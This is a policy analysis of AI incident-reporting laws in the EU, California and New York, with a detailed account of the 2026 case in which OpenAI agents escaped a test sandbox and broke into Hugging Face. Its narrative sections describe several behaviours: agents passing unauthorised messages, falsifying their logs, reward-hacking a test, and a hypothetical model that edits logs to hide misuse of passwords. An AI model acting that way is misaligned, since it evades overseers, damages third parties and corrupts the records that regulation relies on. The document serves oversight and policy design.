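Regulators usually receive notice of a training run before the model has had much chance to do harm. Incident reports come later, and only if an event meets a legal definition. The EU's definition depends on the resulting harm. California and New York share a definition that in most cases requires an injury, a death or a disaster, but also covers a model that deceives its developer without hurting anyone.

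### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

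The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. For example, it doesn't say how much damage counts as serious harm to property.

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article doesn't set a number of days, but the Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, gives a different deadline for each kind of harm.

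| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health (physical or mental), property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the provider can't wait for proof.

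The first report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence of the model's involvement. It also covers what the provider has done or plans to do in response, and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. Later reports add a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. They also describe any related patterns the provider has found while monitoring the model. If the provider doesn't yet know something, it says so.

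Suppose a provider learns on 1 March that its model contributed to a death in February. Its first report is due by 11 March. If it hasn't resolved the incident, it must send an update by 8 April, four weeks after the first report, and at least every four weeks after that. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June, 60 days later.

Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the provider has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the systemic risk. Until then, the provider need only add to the root-cause analysis as information becomes available. If the investigation is slow, the AI Office can therefore wait months for that analysis, which is the most instructive part of the report.

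The Code also expects providers to look for incidents by checking police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and by telling users and business customers how to report problems. Providers need these reports because they often can't see what a user does after a conversation ends. They must keep their records for at least five years.

The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 that follows the Code's list of items. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal says it would have expected the template to include a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

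ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta refused to sign the Code. The Code's deadlines therefore don't bind Meta. If Meta had a model with systemic risk and reported a death after 12 days, the AI Office would have to show that the delay was "undue". The Office could cite the Code's ten-day deadline as a benchmark, but Meta could argue that its circumstances were different.

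### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants. It uses the same definition of a serious incident, but reports normally go to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, providers generally have up to 15 days to report an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights.

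One event can trigger both duties. Suppose a recruitment company builds its software on a general-purpose model, and the software rejects applicants because of their ethnicity. The recruitment company would report to the national authority. If the model has systemic risk and contributed to the discrimination, the model's provider would report to the AI Office.

The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* adds that some providers will report directly to the AI Office, because the amendments give it sole responsibility for their systems.

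The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes the reporting duty for general-purpose models. Providers of those models can use the guidance as an indication, since the definition of a serious incident is the same, but they have no official explanation written for them. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

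### Critical safety incidents in California

SB 53 requires reports only about frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Compromised weights:** someone accesses, changes or copies the model's weights (its parameters) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
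- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer or user loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** the model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

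The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or that evades the control of its developer or user. If a gang directed a model through every step of a $2 billion theft, the theft would probably fall outside the definition, because people oversaw the model throughout.

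A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger, the developer must tell the police or another authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule covers only events that meet the definition of an incident, so it doesn't create a general duty to warn people.

The report to Cal OES could be a single paragraph, because it needs only the same four items as New York's form: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a description and any link to internal use. Sending more information later is optional. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or what it has done to prevent a repeat, both of which the EU's Code requires.

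Under SB 53, developers whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year face a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report. Smaller developers of frontier models, which could include a well-funded start-up with little revenue, have the same duty but face no penalty under the law.

### Internal-use summaries and reports from the public

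Developers above the $500 million limit must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. Developers must send them even when nothing has gone wrong, so the state could learn of a problem before it becomes an incident. Because the law requires only a summary of the developer's own assessment, how much the state learns depends on how thorough that assessment is.

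Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. An outside researcher may also struggle to complete a report, because they would need to explain why the event qualifies and say whether it involved internal use, which often only the developer knows.

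SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report dangers. For this purpose, it defines such incidents more broadly, so that compromised weights count if they lead to property damage or loss. This broader definition only helps determine which employees are protected and doesn't add to what developers must report.

### New York's shorter deadline

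New York's RAISE Act uses California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies it to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, but exempts academic research at accredited universities there. From 1 January 2027, reports will go to the new office within the Department of Financial Services.

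The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't postpone the deadline by delaying a formal finding. California's 15 days start from "discovering" the incident, and SB 53 doesn't specify how certain the developer must be.

New York requires the same kind of internal-use summaries as California. But a developer that wants a schedule other than quarterly needs the office's agreement, while in California it only has to inform Cal OES. New York's penalties are also higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties, too, apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue.

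The office can add reporting rules, including rules on what developers must provide after an incident, so it could require root-cause analyses like those in the EU's Code.

The legislature's original version of the RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, defined a safety incident more broadly. It required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so an event could qualify before anyone was hurt. The final version adopted California's definition when the legislature aligned the two laws. That definition covers four kinds of incident, and only deception doesn't require actual harm.

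### Three cases under the three regimes

To see how the three laws differ, suppose one company has signed the EU's Code and sells a frontier model in Europe, California and New York in 2027.

In the first case, a thief copies the model's weights from the company's servers, but nobody has used them yet. The Code lists copying weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, so the company should report it to the AI Office within five days. In California and New York, the company doesn't have to report the theft, because nobody has died or been injured. If the thief later used the model to injure someone, the company would have to report to both states.

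The company might also dispute the EU duty by arguing that a theft with no further consequences isn't a serious incident. Cybersecurity breaches aren't among the four harms in Article 3(49), and the Code says that the Act's definitions take priority in any conflict. The AI Office could reply that the theft is serious harm to property, even though the company still has a copy of the weights. A company that didn't sign the Code could dispute the duty more easily than a signatory, which would take a considerable risk by not reporting the theft.

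In the second case, the model is fixing software inside the company. A monitoring program flags the model's attempts to use passwords without permission, so the model edits the logs to hide the attempts. An engineer finds the changes, and nobody has been hurt. Because the model deceived its developer to get round monitoring, the company must report the incident to both states if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

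The company is the first to judge whether an event is reportable. It could reasonably decide that this one isn't if the passwords opened only a database of test results, but that decision would be much harder to defend if they opened the servers that hold the model's weights. If the engineer has enough evidence at nine o'clock on a Monday morning, the company has until nine o'clock on Thursday morning to report the incident in New York, and until the Tuesday two weeks later in California.

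The company probably wouldn't have to report this deception in the EU. The Code defines deception and treats it as relevant to assessing risk, but a serious incident requires one of the four harms. If the model's use of the passwords amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach, the answer would again depend on whether such a breach is enough to require reporting.

In the third case, a user asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, follows its wrong answer and spends a week in hospital with serious injuries. This is serious harm to health, so the company must report it to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. The user's decision to take the medicines doesn't rule out a report, because the definition includes indirect harm. The company could still dispute that the chatbot's answer led to the harm if, for example, the user had read the same advice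 elsewhere.

California and New York don't require the company to report the model's bad medical advice. The company hasn't lost control of the model, which was answering a question as designed. Even if the same advice put 60 people in hospital, that wouldn't count as a catastrophe, because bad medical advice isn't one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk.

| Case | EU | California | New York |
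|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no injury yet | Yes under the Code, within 5 days; debatable under the Act alone | No | No |
| Deception during internal use, no harm | Probably not | Yes, within 15 days, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| User in hospital after a chatbot's advice | Yes, within 15 days; within 10 if the user dies | No | No |

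Regulators in Brussels and Sacramento would therefore get very different ideas of the company's problems if they relied only on the reports they received. The states would learn about the deception, and the AI Office would learn about the patient and probably the theft.

### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Suppose an AI agent at a water plant sends a command that would contaminate the supply, and an operator cancels it in time. The model's provider wouldn't have to report this to the AI Office. It would mention the event only if it later had to report a serious incident and found that the two were connected. In California and New York, the event would count as a reportable incident only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way those laws describe.

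This leaves out useful evidence. The cancelled command and a command that poisoned a town could have the same cause, and a regulator that heard about the first might prevent the second. The main difficulty is deciding which near misses to report, because safeguards may block huge numbers of bad outputs, and reporting each one would make the serious cases hard to find. A narrower duty could cover only near misses in which the company's automatic safeguards failed and a person or luck prevented the harm.

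The American definitions also omit many cases of actual damage. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed data worth $900 million, the developer would have to report it only if somebody was injured or the model had used deception that met the legal test. The EU could treat the same event as serious harm to property.

### Failures found in testing

California and New York exclude deception from reportable incidents only when it occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If researchers test whether a model will disable its monitoring, and it does, the developer doesn't have to report the result. If the model deceives them in the same way during an ordinary test of its programming skills, the exclusion doesn't apply, and the developer would have to decide whether the event showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

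The exclusion is sensible. If every test that found deception led to an incident report, the developers that tested most carefully would file the most reports, and others might test less. Regulators also have other ways to learn about test results. California and New York require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model, and providers that follow the EU's Code report their risk assessments to the AI Office.

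In the EU, a test that produces alarming behaviour but no harm isn't a serious incident. It is less clear whether a provider must report a test that causes damage outside the company. The Act's exclusion of models still in research or development suggests not. But ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* describes the duty as applying when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, and the Code covers a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release.

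The case for reporting is stronger if the company already sells an earlier version of the model, since the Commission can treat both versions as one model. It is weaker for a completely new model that nobody outside the company has used. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

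Some purely internal uses don't count as placing a model on the market, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) doesn't extend this exception to models with systemic risk that the provider has built into its own AI system and put into service. On this reading, a provider that uses such a model in its own operations after testing must report serious incidents even if it has no customers for the model.

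### Who can read the reports

California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and protected employees' reports from its public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them by request. The legislature said the information "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This is convincing if a report describes how someone bypassed a model's safeguards, since others could copy the method, or if investigators are still looking for stolen weights. But the exemption has no end date, and the reason is less convincing after the developer has fixed the problem.

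Cal OES or California's attorney general may send the reports to the governor, the legislature, federal authorities and other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase that might cover the AI Office. Under the New York State Senate's text, a report stays exempt from the state's freedom of information law after the office shares it.

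From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report for the legislature and governor with anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies train frontier models, so even a short description could identify one, and Cal OES may therefore publish little beyond counts. A reader might learn that it reviewed two cases of deception, one during internal use, but not which models were involved or how the deception worked.

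The counts will also be easy to misread. Cal OES could report no incidents involving compromised weights even if thieves had copied some without causing any injuries. The yearly report may also leave out tips from the public, because it covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed.

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. This yearly review doesn't have to consider the definition of a critical safety incident, so the state could change which companies must report without reconsidering which incidents count.

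The EU's incident-reporting duty has no comparable public report. Under the Code, the AI Office handles the information it receives according to the Act's confidentiality rules. The Code's commitment to publish summaries covers providers' safety frameworks and reports on their models, not their incident reports. The Code also says that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. According to act legal, this is comparable to the EU's rules on personal-data breaches, under which a company that reports a breach doesn't automatically face a penalty, but doubts remain about how the principle will work in practice.

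None of the three incident-reporting duties requires the company to tell the people affected. The patient in the chatbot case might never learn that the company reported the injury to the AI Office, or what it concluded about the cause.

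## What incident reporting has brought to light

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented test of the incident-reporting duties so far. OpenAI reported it in the EU, and California's emergency office said state law did not require a report. Almost everything the public knows about the break-in comes from OpenAI's publications and from investigators it chose to let in.

### Who knew what, and when

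To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to a test environment without direct internet access. The models escaped and searched for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a research model never meant for release carried out most of this activity, and that GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Many copies of each model were working at once as "agents" on separate tasks, and some had been leaving each other messages without permission since May.

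The table follows OpenAI's timeline, except that the source for the 27 June warning is Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the source for Hugging Face's early contact with the authorities is IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | Some OpenAI staff |
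| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff on call let the test continue | More OpenAI staff |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security investigation; it made repairs and restarted the tests | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The public; Hugging Face also alerted the authorities |
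| 19 to 20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it connected them to the attack | OpenAI, then Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published another | The public |

Some people at OpenAI had signs of trouble about seven weeks before the company understood what its agents had done. In May, one team had seen the agents exchanging messages, but the managers who handled the July outage didn't know this.

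The MEP Brando Benifei, who complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高. But Foo (2026) reported for Reuters on 31 July that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission privately before going public. Anthropic had just announced that its own models had broken into three organisations. The officials weren't answering Benifei, and both accounts could be accurate if he meant that Parliament and the public had to rely on the blog post.

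The Commission can't have had much notice of OpenAI's role, because OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and published the next day.

What American authorities knew is less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, without specifying which ones or when. In late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for information, and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents.

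### Whether the law required a report

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. In the EU, a report was due only if the break-in caused one of the harms listed in the AI Act and if the Act covers models that are still being tested. The break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, but the Act's list of harms doesn't mention such breaches.

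The exemption for testing is a greater obstacle to applying the reporting duty. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and that the reporting duty concerns models already on the market. But the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, and MLex (2026) says it is unclear what happens when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

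The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, argues more simply that GPT-5.6 Sol's provider has to report serious incidents because Sol is a released product available in Europe. OpenAI's August account supports this argument, since it says Sol's agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Even a minor role may be enough, because the Act's definition includes indirect harm. But OpenAI released Sol in the same month as the break-in, and the argument would be weaker if Sol wasn't yet on sale at the time.

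OpenAI would have had a much better case for not reporting the break-in if the research model had acted alone. Even Herbosch, who considers this break-in reportable, warns that later ones may not be.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. This doesn't establish whether OpenAI was legally required to report it, because a cautious company may report an event that it thinks is exempt. In mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Whether the Act covers escaped models was still in question, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

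Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so the only remaining ground for a report was deception of the developer.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the conditions for that ground in July. They found each one uncertain:

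- **Deceiving the developer:** The models got round OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts didn't then show whether they had tried to hide it. METR has since reported that agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, which makes this condition easier to meet.
- **Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour:** OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers only tests meant to bring out deception.
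- **Materially increased catastrophic risk:** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because the damage was limited and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk a little. On the other side, OpenAI itself calls the event a "warning shot" showing that agents can now take dangerous actions that nobody directed.

Cal OES can defend its conclusion on the last condition. But Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence about the logs, and the office doesn't seem to have changed its view since. In September, Mission Local quoted a spokesperson saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

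New York's law uses the same definition and would have led to the same argument if it had been in force. Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois's SB 315 uses that definition too. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes the break-in would have fallen under SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and the company now wants SB 53 strengthened, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

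### What a report would have added

A report to California would have added little to what was already public. OpenAI (2026) had described the event and its link to internal testing in its post of 21 July. Of the four items on the state's form, only the date of the break-in and OpenAI's view of why the event qualified would have been new.

An EU report that followed the Code would have added more information. The table lists some of the questions outsiders asked and the answers available from each source.

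| Question | OpenAI's post of 21 July | Public knowledge after 26 August | State form | EU report under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agents take? | Answers to the test | Also four code repositories, some internal data and login credentials | Short description | The harm and who suffered it |
| What else did they break into? | Part of OpenAI's research network | Also 956 stored secrets at OpenAI and accounts on other services | Not required | The chain of events |
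| Were there earlier warnings? | No mention | Yes, in late May and on 27 June | Not required | Related patterns, in later reports |
| Why did it happen? | The models were fixated on solving the test | Training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating | Not required | Root-cause analysis |
| Did OpenAI handle the warnings well? | No mention | No independent answer | Not required | Only the provider's own account |

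The root cause is probably the most useful of these to other developers. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. During one training run, models had received rewards after probing or exploiting their surroundings, which may have taught the research model to do the same. Other companies that train agents could check for both problems.

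The AI Office might have received some of this before the public did. If OpenAI's reporting period began on 20 July, the Code's five-day deadline fell on 25 July and the first update was due by 22 August, four days before OpenAI's technical report. The public can't tell whether OpenAI met those dates, because Euractiv doesn't give the filing date.

The last question in the table is still open despite the outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. An EU report wouldn't fill this gap either, because OpenAI would be judging its own mistakes.

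A report would have been most useful in late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw agents on the internet without permission. No law clearly required one. The agents hadn't yet caused any known harm of the kind the EU lists, and whether the incident met the American definitions would again have depended on deception and catastrophic risk.

### How many reports regulators have received

Neither the AI Office nor Cal OES appears to have published how many incident reports it has received. Cal OES's first yearly summary is due in January 2027, and its *Reports to the Legislature* listed nothing on SB 53 in late August. Even a count of zero would be hard to interpret. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

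For the EU, the press has pieced together a partial list, all of it about OpenAI.

| Event | Reported to the AI Office? |
|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Yes |
| Takeover of a dormant German wiki, spring | Accounts conflict |
| Activity on RubyGems, a public software registry, May | No formal report as of 18 September |

In September, researchers found that OpenAI's agents had spent two months using the German wiki to pass messages and had written about 18,000 posts there. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the Commission had received a report but wouldn't say when. But Euractiv says OpenAI did not report the incident.

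The two outlets may have understood the same remarks differently. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports Regnier as saying only that the Commission had received "an incident report from OpenAI", which could have been the one about Hugging Face. TNW's account is more specific. The Commission could end the confusion by publishing the date and subject of each report.

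Independent security researchers disclosed the RubyGems case too, saying that OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That would be consistent with OpenAI reporting the gravest event but not a lesser one, though the company may also believe that nothing reportable happened.

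Foo reported that Anthropic briefed the Commission about its three break-ins, but this doesn't establish whether Anthropic filed formal reports. The number of events in the news therefore doesn't show how many reports were filed, even for the few events that are widely known.

### Why a count of reports isn't a count of incidents

A regulator receives a report only if the company notices the incident, decides that the law covers it and then sends the form. The expected number of reports is therefore:

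reports = incidents × share detected × share judged reportable × share filed

Each share applies to the incidents left after the previous step. If there are 100 incidents and companies detect 50% of them, judge 50% of those reportable and file reports on 80% of those, the regulator receives 20 reports. The table shows how many reports the regulator receives when some of these numbers change.

| Invented scenario | Incidents | Detected | Judged reportable | Filed | Reports |
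|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20 |
| More incidents | 150 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| Better detection | 100 | 75% | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| Fewer incidents, all detected | 75 | 100% | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| More incidents, narrower reading of the law | 150 | 50% | 20% | 80% | 12 |

A rise from 20 to 30 reports could mean harm has increased by half, stayed the same or fallen by a quarter. In the last row, incidents rise by half but reports fall to 12 because companies read the definition more narrowly. A regulator that saw only the final column and treated reports as a measure of harm would get three of the four changes wrong.

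Anthropic's case shows that the number of known incidents depends on whether providers look for them. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). A setup mistake had given the models internet access, although they had been told they were in a closed simulation. The review raised the number of known break-ins by Claude from zero to three.

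A company that doesn't look for incidents reports none, so it appears safer on paper. KQED makes a related point about the developers that hadn't disclosed any escapes by late July. Meta, one of those developers, announced in the following weeks that its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

The formula also works only if everyone agrees on what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face case involved two models, and the agents also accessed four accounts on four other services and broke into OpenAI's own systems. A company could reasonably report all of this as one incident or as several. To compare years or companies, a regulator would have to set a rule for counting incidents and keep to it.

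### What aviation and medical devices show

Older reporting systems have had the same problems for decades. In December 1974 a TWA crew flying to Washington misunderstood when they could descend, and their airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

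The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. NASA has received more than two million reports and sends out alerts about the hazards they reveal, such as confusing charts or runway markings.

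NASA doesn't treat the reports as a measure of how common a problem is. Reporting is voluntary, so if 800 pilots report separate cases of flying at the wrong altitude, NASA knows only that it happened at least 800 times. But one good report can be enough to find a confusing chart and fix it.

Regulators can miss most problems when they depend on busy institutions to report them. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that hospitals' medical device problems reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) less than 1% of the time. More serious problems were even less likely to be reported. If 1% of problems are reported, 50 reports represent 5,000 problems, and raising the share to 2% doubles the number of reports even if the number of problems stays the same.

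Later rules required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, but the published figures could still make devices look safer than they were. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the FDA had let some manufacturers report malfunctions in a database that the public couldn't see. For surgical staplers, the public database had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the hidden one had nearly 10,000. The FDA then ended the arrangement and released the old data.

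These figures don't carry over directly to AI. Thousands of hospitals use devices that leave little trace of what went wrong, while the few AI developers can keep detailed logs of what their models do. Anthropic could search its old test runs, which a hospital can't do with past operations. But anonymity is harder to protect in AI than in aviation, where a pilot is one of many thousands. There are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company an anonymous report came from. A developer also has more to lose than a pilot if a report about its best model leaks.

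The aviation system is probably the better model for events like those in late May. OpenAI's staff had seen something odd that hadn't yet hurt anybody, the kind of event near-miss reporting is meant to catch. To copy the system properly, lawmakers would have to let individual employees report, protect them and their companies from punishment for honest mistakes, and give the reports to a body that doesn't also issue fines.

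### Designing a system for AI

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that proposals for AI incident reporting have different and even conflicting designs and goals, and that nobody had comprehensively analysed when each design is appropriate. By its count, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

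Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report an event to depend on how much the government or the public would learn from it. Companies would have to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking and biology, and security failures, even if nobody was hurt. They mainly object to the current state laws because a company has to know whether an event involved deception or increased catastrophic risk before it must report it, even though one purpose of reporting is to find that out.

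To limit the work for companies and regulators, Arnold and Llerena would ask for a simple notice at first and the details later, once the company has dealt with the problem or if officials request them. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. Arnold and Llerena would also let the agency adjust the categories as it learns, because an event that is surprising in 2026 may be routine two years later. This seems sensible, but each adjustment would change the share of incidents that companies judge reportable, so counts from before and after a change couldn't be compared.

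They also warn that if a company has to share its risk assessments but the law doesn't say what an assessment must contain, the company has an incentive to assess very little, because that is the easiest way to comply. California's requirement to summarise internal-use assessments has this weakness. A minimum standard would help, and so would letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that those that look hardest for problems don't suffer for it.

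Reports are also of little use if they stay with an agency that can't act on them. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that sign a confidentiality agreement. The AI Office received a report on the Hugging Face break-in, but Cal OES, in OpenAI's home state of California, said none was required. Without a confidentiality agreement, American officials may have to rely on what OpenAI publishes or what they can subpoena.

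### What news-based databases catch

Anyone can follow AI incidents through databases built from news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects articles and uses AI to summarise and classify them. Its first entry on the break-in, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI announced its role and months before any regulator's public summary.

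These databases can include events that companies have no legal duty to report. Journalists can write about events such as agents using an abandoned German wiki without proving serious harm or catastrophic risk. News coverage also includes events that outsiders discovered, such as those involving the wiki and RubyGems, while legally required reporting depends on a company noticing its own incident and deciding that it qualifies.

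Counting entries would be even less reliable than counting official reports, because one incident can have several entries. The OECD has at least three entries for the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) followed a week after the first. *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), from August, is mainly about OpenAI's two-week pause in developing and testing its advanced models.

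The AI-written explanations contain mistakes as well. One of the three lists the system involved as ChatGPT, but the agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. A researcher who relied on that explanation to compare how many incidents released and unreleased models cause would put this case in the wrong group.

News databases also can't include incidents that journalists haven't heard about. OpenAI's staff saw the first warning in late May, but journalists didn't learn of it until 26 August, when OpenAI decided to publish it.

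## How regulators can check what providers tell them

A provider writes its own training-data summary, calculates its own compute figure and decides whether a failure counts as a serious incident. A regulator that suspects a false or empty answer can demand the underlying evidence or run technical tests of the claim. A few companies also voluntarily let in outside assessors, who have learned things that none of the three duties would have required the companies to disclose.

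### What the AI Office can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. Under Article 93, it can tell the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

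*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that under Article 101 a provider risks a fine for refusing a request for information, as well as for breaking the rules. It also risks a fine for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This helps with vague disclosures. The AI Office might struggle to prove that "region-specific portals" is an unlawful answer on a public form, but it can ask OpenAI for the ranked list of domains and the crawler's logs, and a false reply would itself be an offence.

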